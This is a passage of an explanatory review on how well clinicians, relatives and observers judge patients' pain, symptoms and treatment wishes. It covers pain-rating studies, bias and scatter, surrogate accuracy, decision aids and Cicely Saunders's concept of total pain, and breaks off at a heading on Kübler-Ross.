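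Clinicians burn out more than other people, but the gap is smaller than we would expect if contact with suffering caused most burnout. Cairns and colleagues cite American burnout rates of 37.9% for physicians and 27.8% for the general population. Another American study found burnout in 49.6% of medical students and 35.7% of college graduates of similar age. The extra cases could as easily come from long hours as from contact with suffering. The percentages are also unreliable, because estimates for medical students range from 7% to 75.2% depending on the country, the questionnaire and the cut-off.

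Trials are more convincing because they change something about the job. In 2017, Panagioti and colleagues pooled controlled studies of attempts to reduce burnout in physicians. Changes to the organisation, such as different shifts or a lighter workload, reduced burnout by about 0.45 of a standard deviation. Measures aimed at the physicians, such as mindfulness courses, reduced it by 0.18. Physicians in both kinds of study kept seeing sick people, so a good part of their burnout must have come from how they worked. The trials don't show whether the same changes would restore empathy, and the Lausanne results give some reason to doubt it.

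### People who record and transcribe testimony

Clinicians can usually do something for the person who is suffering, but an interviewer can do little except listen, and a transcriber cannot ask whether the speaker is all right. Laub wrote in a 1992 essay that someone who listens to a trauma survivor comes to experience part of the trauma himself. Interpreters at South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which heard from victims of apartheid-era violence, had to speak in the first person when they repeated witnesses' testimony. One told the journalist Antjie Krog that it was hard to keep any distance while saying "I".

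Kiyimba and O'Reilly studied people who transcribe research interviews and warned in 2016 that this work can cause secondary traumatic stress. A transcriber may have to replay the worst passage several times to get the words right, often alone and without the support that researchers arrange for interviewees. The research consists mostly of small interview studies, which can show that some transcribers suffer but not how many.

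The statistical evidence is better for journalists who sort through violent footage from members of the public. Feinstein and colleagues surveyed 116 of them for a 2014 study. Those who viewed the footage more frequently had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and depression, and frequency mattered more than how long they had been doing the work. If the same is true of transcribers, spacing out the worst recordings may help them more than limiting their years in the job.

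## How accurately clinicians judge pain and symptoms

Studies of pain judgment, unlike surveys of self-rated empathy, compare clinicians' ratings of their patients' pain with the patients' own ratings on the same scale. The clinicians' ratings are usually lower.

In 2018 Seers and colleagues reviewed 80 studies, with 20,496 patients, that compared professionals' ratings of pain with patients' own. They counted a difference only if it was at least a tenth of the scale. Professionals rated pain lower than patients did in 62 studies (78%), about the same in 17 and higher in one. The gap tended to widen as patients' pain grew. Poor methods don't explain the result, because eleven of the studies had more than 200 patients, sound sampling and raters who did not know each other's answers, and ten of those eleven also found underestimation.

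Prkachin, Solomon and Ross (2007), in *Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers*, describe an emergency department study by Puntillo and colleagues in which nurses' pain ratings were between 54% and 68% as high as patients'. At those rates, a nurse would rate a patient's eight as a four or a five. The nurses were most accurate for headaches, fractures and trapped nerves, and least accurate for abdominal pain, skin infections and injuries to muscles and joints. Visible damage can't fully explain these differences, because headaches aren't visible and were still among the conditions nurses judged best.

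### Why the patient's number is the standard

Calling this underestimation assumes that the patient's rating is right. Prkachin and colleagues keep the word "underestimation" but admit that researchers disagree about whether patients' ratings should be the gold standard, even though only the patient feels the pain.

There are good reasons to doubt that patients' ratings accurately measure their pain. A woman who has had kidney stones may call a broken wrist a five out of ten, while someone who has never felt anything worse calls it a nine. A patient who expects the staff to discount what he says may add two points, and a stoical one may subtract two. If enough patients add points, a clinician who subtracts them is judging correctly.

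If two groups of observers watch the same videos of the same patients and one group gives lower ratings, the difference can't come from how the patients used the scale. It shows that something about the observers affects their judgment, though not which group is right. A clinician who disregards a patient's rating also needs another basis for judgment, and often has only an impression.

### Bias and scatter

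A clinician can be wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. Suppose that a nurse rates five patients from 0 to 10.

| Patient | Own rating | Nurse's rating | Error | Error after adding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| B | 5 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| C | 6 | 5 | −1 | +1 |
| D | 8 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| E | 8 | 7 | −1 | +1 |

Her average error, or bias, is −2. Her errors also vary around that average, which is scatter. A common measure of overall error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared errors. Here it is (1 + 9 + 1 + 16 + 1)/5 = 5.6. It always splits into two parts:

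mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors

To see why, we can write each error as the bias b plus a deviation dᵢ from it. Its square is b² + 2bdᵢ + dᵢ². The deviations sum to zero, so averaging over all the patients removes the middle term and leaves b² plus the average of dᵢ², which is the variance. In the example, b² is 4 and the variance is (1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 1)/5 = 1.6.

If the nurse learns that she rates pain two points too low on average, she can add two to every rating, which removes her bias and reduces her mean squared error to 1.6. Adding any other number would not reduce it further, because the remaining error comes from differences between her errors, which a constant doesn't change. She still rates D, whose pain is an eight, below C, whose pain is a six. If she uses her ratings to decide who gets morphine first, she will treat C before D, even though D is in more pain.

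The widening gap that Seers and colleagues found needs a different correction. If a nurse rates every patient's pain at 70% of the patient's own rating, she is 0.6 too low for a patient at two and 3 too low for a patient at ten. Dividing her ratings by 0.7 corrects both, but adding a constant can't. Part of the widening may also come from the ends of the scale. Nobody can overestimate a ten or underestimate a zero, so even a nurse whose errors were random would be too low on average for the worst pain and too high for no pain. Heikkinen and colleagues found a similar pattern after prostate surgery, when nurses were most likely to overestimate if the patient reported no pain. But the nurses tended to underestimate even mild pain, where they had room to err upwards, so the ends of the scale don't fully explain the underestimation.

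The variation in clinicians' errors from patient to patient gets less attention than their average error, but may matter more. In a 1983 study, Teske, Daut and Cleeland found a correlation of only 0.38 between nurses' and patients' pain ratings, so one accounted for about 14% of the variation in the other. Several later studies found an even weaker relationship, or none. Telling those nurses to add two points to every rating would have corrected their average without improving their judgment of which patients were in the most pain.

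### How an observer infers pain

Prkachin and colleagues divide the communication of pain into three stages. The patient feels pain, then shows it through words, posture or facial expression, and an observer judges how much pain there is. Information can be lost when the patient expresses the pain or when the observer interprets that expression.

In a 1994 experiment, Prkachin, Berzins and Mercer filmed the faces of people with shoulder pain while they did exercises that hurt. Observers who judged the pain from the faces gave ratings 50% to 80% lower than the patients' own. Some of that gap must be due to pain that didn't show, since people can keep their faces fairly still through a good deal of it.

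The model then divides the observer's judgment into sensitivity, which is the ability to tell more pain from less, and response bias, which is how readily the observer attributes pain to anyone. Poor sensitivity would scatter the nurse's ratings and put patients in the wrong order, while response bias would produce the two missing points. Prkachin and colleagues list four influences on response bias: how much pain the observer has seen, whether she suspects the patient of exaggerating, how empathic she is, and her relationship to the patient. They found much less research on what affects sensitivity. The observer's judgment helps determine whether she treats the patient, comforts him or does nothing.

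One study in their review helps show what a person can know about pain without having felt it. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer tested twelve people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition that leaves people with little or no ability to feel it. They judged the shoulder patients' faces much as healthy people did, apparently because they had learned what pain looks like from a lifetime of seeing it on others. But when they watched videos of people being injured, edited so that nobody reacted, they rated the pain lower than healthy people did. They were worse at judging how much an injury would hurt, which most people can estimate from their own injuries. With only twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a small difference in how the two groups read faces.

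### Whether experienced staff underestimate more

Solomon's (2001) review, *Congruence between health professionals' and patients' pain ratings*, concluded that clinicians with more experience seem to underestimate patients' pain more. On a burns unit, for example, Choinière and colleagues found that more experienced nurses tended to underestimate patients' pain, while less experienced nurses tended to overestimate it. As nurses gain experience, they may therefore stop overestimating pain before they begin to underestimate it.

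The evidence that experienced staff underestimate pain more is mixed. Prkachin and colleagues cite two other studies that found this effect and four that did not. Like many of the surveys of medical students, these studies mostly compared different people instead of following the same people over time.

The kind of experience matters as well as the amount. In 2001, Prkachin, Solomon and colleagues showed the shoulder videos to physiotherapists and occupational therapists, people who had lived with someone in chronic pain, and people with little experience of either sort. All three groups rated the pain lower than the patients did, but the therapists gave lower ratings than the inexperienced group and the family members gave higher ones. Both experienced groups had seen a great deal of pain, so exposure alone can't explain the difference between them.

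### Experiments on exposure

In a 2004 laboratory experiment, Prkachin, Mass and Mercer tested the effect of exposure to others' pain separately from the other effects of a clinical career. Observers watched short clips of faces, some showing moderate pain and some none, and said whether each showed pain. Before every test clip, one group saw no clips of strong pain, while the others saw one, five or ten. The more strong pain observers had seen, the less willing they were to say that a face showed pain, but their ability to tell the two kinds of test clip apart did not change.

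Researchers can tell whether an observer has become more cautious or worse at reading faces by looking at both her correct answers and her false alarms. Suppose she says "pain" for 80 of 100 painful clips and, wrongly, for 20 of 100 neutral ones. If she only becomes more cautious about saying "pain", both numbers drop, to about 69 and 12. If she becomes worse at reading faces, she misses more of the painful clips without making fewer false alarms. Exposure to strong pain made observers more cautious.

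Grégoire's doctoral thesis, *Corrélats comportementaux et neuronaux de l'exposition répétée à la douleur d'autrui* (2016), reports two experiments in which participants, none of whom worked in healthcare, rated pain instead of answering yes or no. In the first, a session of about 45 minutes, one group repeatedly saw clips of patients in intense pain, and the other saw the same patients exercising their healthy shoulder. After each clip, participants looked at a photograph of a different patient for two seconds and marked that person's pain on a line from "no pain" to "worst imaginable pain". Ratings averaged 46.6 out of 100 in the group that had seen intense pain and 59.1 in the other.

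The second experiment added a group that saw frightened faces. As in the first experiment, seeing pain lowered later pain ratings compared with seeing neutral faces. The fear group's ratings did not differ clearly from those of either other group. In the published version, *Repeated exposure to others' pain reduces vicarious pain intensity estimation*, Grégoire, Coll and colleagues (2016) urge caution about this result in one place but state in another that fear also biases pain ratings. Caution is warranted, because each group had only sixteen or seventeen people in the final analysis.

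### Adaptation, comparison and suspicion

These experiments are often taken to mean that seeing pain dulls people to it. Perceptual adaptation is one version of this idea. *Facial expression adaptation impairs perceived social signal across expressions* notes that, in earlier research, looking at an expression made the same expression seem less intense afterwards. If this adaptation alone explained Grégoire's results, frightened faces should have had little effect on ratings of pain, but the result for fear is too uncertain to test this.

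Grégoire and his colleagues also suggest that people who see a lot of distress start to dampen their own alarm, as the acupuncturists in Decety and Cheng's study may have done. The rating experiments did not measure alarm, so this remains a guess.

A simpler explanation is that people who have seen worse pain have more to compare with, so a moderate grimace looks mild to them. The top of the scale in Grégoire's experiment was labelled "worst imaginable pain", and someone who has just watched a dozen people in agony may imagine a more extreme pain than before. They could then give a patient a lower rating even if their impression of the patient hadn't changed. This would fit the finding that observers could still tell pain from no pain. It would also fit the difference between therapists and family members, because therapists can compare a patient with hundreds of others, while family members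 mostly compare the patient's bad days with the good ones.

If comparison is the cause, experienced nurses still notice pain but use the scale differently from their patients. Researchers could test this by asking nurses to match a patient's pain to something both nurse and patient have felt, such as a heated pad at a fixed temperature. The difference would still matter on a ward where staff choose a dose by the pain score. An effect that appears within an hour in a laboratory may also have little to do with what happens over twenty years of nursing.

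Suspicion also lowers ratings, without any extra exposure. In 2006, Kappesser, Williams and Prkachin showed doctors and nurses the shoulder patients' faces. Those who saw only the face rated the pain about 4 points too low on a 15-point scale. Those who also saw the patient's own rating rated it 2.5 points too low. A third group saw both and was told that some patients were faking pain to get opioids. Their ratings were about 3.5 points too low, so suspicion cancelled about two thirds of the benefit of seeing the patient's rating.

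It can be reasonable to trust everyone a little less when some people are lying and nobody can tell which, but honest patients then get lower ratings because of what others have done. The second group's ratings are more puzzling. This group had no special reason for suspicion and knew the patients' own ratings, yet still gave lower ones. They may have thought they were rating how much pain the face showed. Or they may have thought the patients were exaggerating anyway, as doctors sometimes do when prejudice makes them doubt a particular group.

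### Why lay people overestimate sadness and fear

People who judge strangers' emotions tend to make the opposite error, overestimating negative emotions. Genzer, Rubin and colleagues, in *Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception* (2026), ran seven studies with 2,463 participants, who were not chosen for clinical experience. In the first, 201 Americans read short accounts of real events and rated how the writers had felt on a 1-to-7 scale. On average, they rated negative emotions such as sadness and anger 0.4 points higher than the writers had. Israelis who watched videos of people telling emotional stories overestimated negative emotions by about 0.7 points. So did people who listened to a stranger's story in a live online call, whether or not they could see the speaker. Participants misjudged positive emotions by less or not at all.

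To check whether people simply give high ratings to any emotional story, Genzer and colleagues had listeners in another study rate their own feelings about the story. Those ratings were about as high as the storyteller's, so the overestimate seems to arise only when people judge someone else. It almost disappeared among couples. New parents who rated each other's moods every evening for three weeks overestimated negative feelings by 0.06 of a point, and a second sample of couples showed no significant error.

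Participants in a separate survey believed that other people usually underestimate how strongly they feel. That belief could lead patients to complain that clinicians misunderstand them, even when the clinicians judge their feelings correctly. But it can't explain the gap in pain studies, where researchers compare actual ratings.

In the shoulder studies, people with no clinical experience rated pain lower than the patients did, and therapists rated it lower still. Clinical work may therefore explain some of how far therapists underestimate pain, but the general tendency to underestimate it must come from something about pain or how people come to judge it.

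The results may differ because the observers had different evidence. Genzer's participants heard or read a story, and stories explain why someone feels bad. The observers in the shoulder study saw a face for a few seconds. When Kappesser's clinicians also had the patient's own pain rating, their underestimate shrank by more than a third. But nurses on a ward can talk to their patients, and they still underestimate pain.

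Unlike a storyteller in a psychology experiment, a patient in pain may also be asking for something, such as opioids, a scan or time off work, which gives the clinician a reason to wonder whether the patient is exaggerating. *A child in pain* notes that people discount others' pain less when the sufferer is a relative or resembles them, or when a diagnosis accounts for the pain. Each of these could also make the pain easier to believe.

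The people being judged may also differ in how they report what they feel. Genzer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether listeners overestimate storytellers' feelings or storytellers play them down to seem resilient, though they think underreporting is unlikely to explain the same result in so many settings. If patients tend to overstate their pain because they want relief, and storytellers understate their sadness because they want to look composed, observers could judge both accurately and still appear to underestimate pain and overestimate sadness.

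Separating these explanations requires studies of the combinations not yet tested. Experienced nurses could judge Genzer's videos, and lay people could read accounts of pain written by people who had rated their own pain privately and had nothing to gain from a high rating. If the nurses overestimated sadness as much as everyone else, their low ratings of pain would be weaker evidence of a general loss of feeling for patients.

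### Whether underestimating pain harms patients

Underestimating pain could harm patients by delaying treatment, and Cleeland and colleagues found in 1994 that cancer patients whose doctors disagreed with them about their pain had much worse pain control. Other studies found the reverse. Perreault and Dionne asked patients with recent back pain and their physiotherapists to rate the patients' pain at the start of treatment. Four weeks later, patients whose physiotherapists had underestimated their pain had improved more.

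Prkachin and colleagues suggest that a clinician who plays down a patient's pain may encourage the patient to get moving. Another explanation is that back pain fluctuates. A patient who comes in on his worst day rates his pain unusually high, so his physiotherapist's rating is likely to be lower than his, and he is likely to feel better a month later whatever she does. An observational study can't rule this out.

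### Letting patients report their own symptoms

Clinicians also miss symptoms altogether. Doctors who run cancer trials usually record the side effects themselves. In 2015, Di Maio and colleagues compared these records with patients' questionnaires from three trials, covering 1,090 breast and lung cancer patients and six side effects, including nausea, diarrhoea and loss of appetite. Depending on the side effect, doctors had failed to record 41% to 74% of the cases patients reported, and 13% to 50% even of those that patients said troubled them "very much". A side effect can go unrecorded because the patient forgets it or doesn't mention it, or because the doctor doesn't think it worth writing down.

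Clinicians' records of symptoms are still useful. In 2009 the oncologist Ethan Basch and colleagues compared the symptom reports of 163 lung cancer patients with those of their clinicians. Patients reported symptoms earlier and more often, and their reports matched their day-to-day health more closely. But clinicians' reports better predicted bad outcomes such as death. This may be because clinicians judge how dangerous a symptom such as fatigue is, while patients report how much it limits everyday activities such as climbing stairs.

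Basch and colleagues then tested what happens when patients report symptoms directly. They randomly assigned 766 people having chemotherapy for advanced cancer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, to usual care or to a computer system where they regularly rated twelve common symptoms. The system emailed a nurse if a symptom was severe or getting worse, and doctors saw a summary at each appointment. After six months, quality of life had improved for 34% of the patients who reported symptoms and 18% of those in usual care. Over the first year, 34% of the patients who reported symptoms went to an emergency department, compared with 41% of those in usual care. In 2017 the researchers reported median survival of 31.2 months with symptom reporting and 26.0 months without.

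Five extra months of life is as much as some cancer drugs provide, and the result drew a lot of attention. Better symptom control might prolong life by letting patients stay on chemotherapy longer, or by catching complications early. Nurses acted on about three quarters of the alerts, so the trial tested quick responses as well as more accurate reporting. It took place in only one specialist hospital.

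In a larger trial, PRO-TECT, Basch and colleagues assigned 52 community cancer practices across the United States, with 1,191 patients, to weekly symptom surveys or usual care. In 2022 they reported that the surveys had modestly improved patients' physical function, symptom control and quality of life after three months. The final results, published in 2025, showed practically no difference in survival. The survival gain in the first trial may have been partly luck, or the New York hospital may have been better placed to act on what patients reported. In both trials, asking patients directly made their lives somewhat better without requiring clinicians to become better judges of pain.

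## How well clinicians and relatives predict what patients want

A nurse can rate a patient's pain correctly and still not know what he would give up to relieve it. Suppose two men with cancer both rate their pain at eight out of ten, and more morphine would bring it down to three but leave them asleep for most of the day. One wants the extra dose, but the other refuses it because he wants to be awake for his daughter's visit. Judging their pain more accurately wouldn't help the nurse predict their choices. She needs to know what else each man cares about and how much.

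Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients’ preferences matter*, call this task preference diagnosis, which they define as inferring what a patient would choose if he were fully informed. Writing for the King's Fund, a British health think tank, they put the idea as a formula:

T = f(D_M, D_P)

The right treatment depends on both the medical diagnosis and the "preference diagnosis", the doctor's judgment of what the patient wants. One view is that the two matter about equally in much of modern medicine, but that doctors train for years in the first and hardly at all in the second.

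### The silent misdiagnosis

Mulley and colleagues illustrate the problem with two women who have breast surgery. Linda, 58, learns that she never had cancer and that the hospital mixed up her biopsy results. The hospital investigates and she considers suing. Susan, 78, has heart failure and does have cancer. After her mastectomy she learns that a friend of the same age chose hormone treatment instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer troubled her. Susan would have chosen the same if she had known about it. She tells nobody, so her surgeon never finds out that he made a mistake. Mulley and colleagues call this a "silent misdiagnosis".

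Their most striking evidence is about women like Susan. They write that doctors believe 71% of breast cancer patients rate keeping their breast as a top priority, when only 7% do. Doctors also believe that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy give top priority to living as long as possible, when the true figure is 59%. They repeated these numbers in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), published in the BMJ, a medical journal.

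The numbers come from very small surveys. Mulley and colleagues cite *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010), which had an average of 17 patients and 21 clinicians per survey. *Decision making about breast cancer treatment* (Lee, Levin and Sepucha, 2008), an earlier conference presentation, appears to report the same surveys. Breast cancer survivors and clinicians picked the three considerations that mattered most to patients' decisions. Fourteen clinicians and 15 patients answered about surgery, and 27 clinicians and 17 patients answered about drug treatment. The percentages are consistent with ten of the 14 clinicians and one of the 15 patients naming keeping the breast as a top consideration, and 26 of the 27 clinicians and ten of the 17 patients naming living longer.

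The 71% may be the share of clinicians who put keeping the breast among the three goals that matter most, not an estimate of how many patients want to keep it. A surgeon might pick that goal because it helps a woman choose between removing the lump and removing the breast, even if she cares more about other things. *Measuring decision quality* supports this reading with a larger sample of 383 women, who rated the importance of several goals from 0 to 10. Nearly all gave very high ratings to preventing the cancer from coming back in the breast, whichever operation they had. Keeping the breast was rarely the main goal, but its average rating was much higher among women who had only the lump removed (6.6) than among those who had a mastectomy (3.0).

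Some of the disagreement may also come from who answered the surveys. In the 2008 surveys, 87% of patients but 4% of clinicians rated preserving fertility as unimportant. That could easily happen if most of the patients were past the age of having children while the clinicians were thinking of patients of all ages.

The surveys still give some reason to think that clinicians overlook particular concerns. Lee, Hultman and Sepucha report that in the survey on breast reconstruction, about a third of patients but none of the clinicians put avoiding a prosthesis among the main goals. But Lee, Belkora and colleagues (2011), in *The quality of decisions about breast cancer surgery*, found that 90.9% of patients had the operation that matched their goals. The researchers surveyed the women only once, after surgery, so some women may have adjusted their stated goals to fit the operation they had.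 Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a gap as wide as the one between 71% and 7%.

### How well relatives do

When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide, most American states direct clinicians to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. To test whether surrogates can do this, researchers ask a patient who can still decide whether she would want doctors to restart her heart in a hypothetical situation, such as a coma from which she is unlikely to recover. They then ask her relative separately to predict her answer.

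In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 situations. The surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have assigned. Discussing the patient's wishes with her did not improve surrogates' predictions either.

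Some individual studies contradict the last finding. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a review of studies about losing mental capacity, includes a study of 50 pairs that linked earlier discussion to markedly higher accuracy. The review reports a median agreement of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%. But people who have already discussed dying may also know each other better in other ways. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites research in which planning for future care did not predict how accurately people reported their partners' preferences. It also cites evidence that discussion mainly makes surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know", so it could make them more confident without making them more accurate.

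Clinicians seem to predict patients' wishes less accurately than relatives do. *Substituted judgment* (1991) compared how well family members and primary care doctors predicted whether chronically ill older patients would want resuscitation in their current health and if they developed dementia. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report that several studies have found physicians less accurate than surrogates. A doctor may know far more than a patient's wife about what resuscitation will do, and has probably seen many people die after it, but she is more likely to know whether her husband would think it worthwhile.

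*End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026), a review of research on intensive care, cites a study in which the orders in medical records agreed with patients' stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. These patients had already said what they wanted, so much of the mismatch may come from failures to ask, listen or write things down, which better prediction would not fix.

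### Projection and the calm-distressed gap

One reason for these errors is projection, in which people assume that others want what they would want themselves. This is often a reasonable starting point, since married couples agree about many things, but people find it hard to correct for the differences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) reports that surrogates believed they should follow their partners' wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Part of the difference came from attitudes to risk. A cautious woman could understand exactly what her husband hopes for and still turn down a risky operation that he would accept.

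Doctors also project their own preferences onto patients. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* advises them not to ask themselves what they would do in the situation, or what they would tell a spouse or parent, because the patient may value the risks and benefits differently.

Another source of error is what the economist George Loewenstein called the hot-cold empathy gap. A person is in a "cold" state when calm and comfortable, and in a "hot" state when strongly affected by something like pain, fear, thirst or craving. Loewenstein argued that people in one state misjudge what they would want in the other, and that they make the same mistake about other people. A rested doctor may know how frightened a patient is but underestimate how much the fear changes what the patient will accept.

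In a survey published in 1990, Maurice Slevin and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy in return for three more months of life. Of the people with cancer, 42% said yes, compared with 10% of healthy people, 6% of cancer doctors and none of the radiotherapists. Fear of death is one explanation for the difference. But the doctors also knew more about what such chemotherapy does, and someone who has only a few months left may value another three months highly even if she is not afraid.

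The gap also makes it harder to say what a correct prediction is. In a small study from 1984, women who had planned to give birth without anaesthesia tended to change their minds during active labour, then return to their original preference a month later. A prediction of either preference would have been right at one time and wrong at another. Surrogate studies have the same difficulty, because the patients are usually answering calmly about a coma or dementia they have never had. The 68% figure therefore measures how well relatives predict patients' guesses about themselves. Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008) argue that the evidence undermines the moral case for asking surrogates to decide as the patient would have.

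### What a majority can tell about one patient

Suppose 65 of 100 unconscious patients would want a certain treatment. A doctor who has treated thousands of similar people knows the proportion, but not which patients would want the treatment. If she predicts "yes" for everyone, she is right about 65 patients and wrong about the 35 who would refuse. She is then nearly as accurate as the relatives in the Shalowitz review, even though she has learned nothing about the individual patients.

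The table compares her with three other imaginary predictors.

| Predictor | Right about the 65 who want it | Right about the 35 who don't | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Assumes patients want what she would want | 42.25 | 12.25 | 54.5 |
| Relative with some personal knowledge | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| Knows a feature that divides the patients | 45 | 30 | 75 |

The second row is an average over many people who project their own wishes onto patients. If 65% of them and 65% of patients would want the treatment, and each person's wishes are unrelated to their patient's, they correctly predict "yes" in 0.65 × 0.65 of cases and "no" in 0.35 × 0.35, for a total of 54.5%. Projection is more accurate when the person predicting and the patient are alike.

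The relatives in the third row get only three more patients right than the doctor does, but they identify 18 of the 35 people who would refuse treatment, while she identifies none. They also wrongly predict that 15 people who want the treatment would refuse it. Whether their predictions are an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If giving an unwanted treatment is twice as bad as withholding a wanted one, the doctor's 35 errors count as 70, and the relatives' errors count as 15 plus twice 17, or 49. With that weighting, even withholding treatment from everybody would be better than treating everybody, because its 65 errors would count as 65.

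The last row shows how experience with many patients can help. Suppose half the patients live independently and 90% of them want the treatment, while the other half need constant care and 40% of them want it. A doctor who has noticed this can say yes for the first group and no for the second, and she will be right about 75 of every 100 patients. But she is now wrong about the 20 people in the second group who want to be treated. More detailed knowledge would reduce the number she gets wrong, but she still couldn't recognise those patients unless something distinguished them from the others.

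Real studies show the same pattern. In one about hypothetical strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 195 of 200 patients wanted a drug that dissolves blood clots. Their surrogates were right 96% of the time, which sounds excellent, but always saying yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Only one of the five surrogates whose patients would refuse the drug predicted the refusal. The researchers also calculated kappa, which compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that chance would produce, given how often each side says yes:

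κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Here pₒ is 0.96 and pₑ is about 0.951, so kappa is only 0.18. Opinion was more divided on whether the patient would join a certain kind of drug trial, and kappa for that question fell to −0.02.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a majority rule in 2007. Their rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates facing the same situations were right in 78.4%. The situations were probably easier than those in the full review, which would explain why both scored above 68%. The rule used no information about individual patients, so it was wrong about everyone with unusual wishes. In one survey that the researchers cite, 75% of adults would not want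 to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, but the other quarter might. More elaborate software could take account of age, religion and other characteristics. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* found that 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea, though they wanted to make the final decision themselves.

### What decision aids change

If the patient can still decide, a clinician can ask her what she wants instead of predicting it, but her answer may rest on a misunderstanding. *Importance of decision quality in breast cancer care* (Sepucha and Belkora, 2010) cites a study in which patients thought chemotherapy would cut their risk of recurrence by about 80%, at least twice the real benefit. In another study, nearly nine in ten heart patients believed that a procedure to open a narrowed artery would reduce their risk of a heart attack, although good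 evidence showed that it would not do so in patients with their condition.

Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that describe the options, give the chances of each outcome and help patients think about which outcomes matter to them. They can change what people choose:

| Decision | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy for early breast cancer | 87% | 57% |
| Surgery for abnormal bleeding from the womb | 48% | 38% |
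| Surgery or an artery-opening procedure for stable angina | 75% | 58% |
| Surgery for a slipped disc | 47% | 32% |
| Surgery for a narrowed spinal canal | 29% | 39% |

The first three comparisons come from randomised trials, and in the trial on bleeding an interviewer also helped the women work out what they wanted. Choices about surgery moved in opposite directions for the two back conditions, as expected if patients were responding to the facts, because slipped discs usually improve without surgery and narrowed spinal canals usually don't. Mulley and colleagues also cite a 2011 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, in which decision aids reduced demand for major elective surgery by about 20% across 11 trials.

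These trials support the idea of a silent misdiagnosis better than the breast cancer surveys do. When the share of women having surgery falls from 48% to 38%, at least ten in every hundred would have had an operation that they would have turned down with more information and a chance to talk it over. The true number could be higher, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. But a doctor could predict perfectly what an uninformed patient will say and still be wrong by the standard of Mulley and colleagues, which is what she would say if she understood the options. The surrogate studies judge predictions by what patients actually say, so a relative and a doctor can both be "right" about a choice that the patient would later regret.

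Some of the evidence is weaker than Mulley and colleagues suggest. They emphasize an observational study in which 40% fewer men wanted prostate surgery after learning that it can cause sexual problems. A footnote mentions two later trials, both too small to be conclusive. One found a similar drop, but in the other more men chose surgery. Mulley and Elwyn also have a stake in the subject, since Mulley receives royalties from decision aids and Elwyn founded a group that develops them.

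A doctor can't learn from a decision aid what a particular woman fears, so Mulley and colleagues also recommend a structured conversation. The doctor first explains that there is more than one reasonable treatment and that the choice depends on what matters to the patient. He then describes the options and watches how she reacts. If she asks what she should do, he tells her what he thinks her priorities are, recommends a treatment and asks whether it feels right. She can then correct him before the operation, which Susan never had the chance to do.

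A similar conversation might help relatives. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes a 1997 study of 60 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates who listened while the patient discussed her values with a member of the research team then predicted her treatment wishes more accurately than surrogates who had not listened. The study was small, and ordinary family discussions have a poor record of helping. Perhaps it helped that the surrogate only had to listen while someone with no opinion of his own asked the questions.

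## What hospice workers and death doulas learn from the dying

Two of the best-known ideas about dying came from doctors who listened to their patients. Cicely Saunders, working in London, developed the concept of "total pain", which hospices still use. Elisabeth Kübler-Ross proposed five stages of dying from her work in Chicago, but later research has mostly failed to support them.

### Saunders and total pain

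Saunders had been a nurse and then a social worker before she qualified as a doctor in 1957. She soon began work at St Joseph's, a hospice in east London, where she recorded conversations with patients. *Total pain in the indirect victims of the desaparecidos* describes one of the most famous. Saunders asked a Mrs Hinson how she was, and the answer covered physical, emotional, social and spiritual trouble. Mrs Hinson said the pain had begun in her back, "but now it seems that all of me is wrong". She then talked about her other symptoms, her husband and son, who would have lost pay if they had stayed at home with her, and how good it was to feel safe again.

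Saunders introduced the term "total pain" in 1964 to cover physical, emotional, social and spiritual distress together. She thought that each kind of distress made the others worse, so treating only the back pain of a patient like Mrs Hinson would not help her much. According to *Extending the concept of total pain to cancer survivorship*, the idea came from many conversations with patients, some of them brief.

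Saunders also changed how patients received painkillers. Doctors often waited until a dying patient was in pain before giving the next dose of morphine, partly because they feared addiction. She gave regular doses to stop the pain from coming back, and did not see the addiction, heavy sedation or growing tolerance that doctors expected. This also relieved some of the fear, because patients who know the pain will soon return dread it while they wait.

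*The meaning of "total pain" in the context of living and dying* reports that Saunders suggested attending to total pain reduces the need for painkillers and sedatives. That is plausible for a man who lies awake worrying about his family's rent. To show it, though, she would have needed to compare her patients with similar patients who got the same drugs but no help with their worries.

Saunders drew on more than her patients' words. Rattner (2023), in *‘Total pain’*, traces part of the concept to her Christianity and to the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who wrote about finding meaning in suffering. Rattner particularly questions the concept's assumption that patients' reactions to their coming death contribute heavily to their pain. A nurse who assumes this may interpret a complaint about the food as a sign that the patient fears death.

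*Visually representing total pain at the end of life through photovoice* adds that Saunders never defined total pain well, which is one reason people interpret it in several ways. The vagueness has probably helped the idea last. Nurses can use total pain to decide what to ask about, but it makes few predictions, so a patient with no spiritual distress isn't evidence against it.

### Kübler-Ross and the five stages

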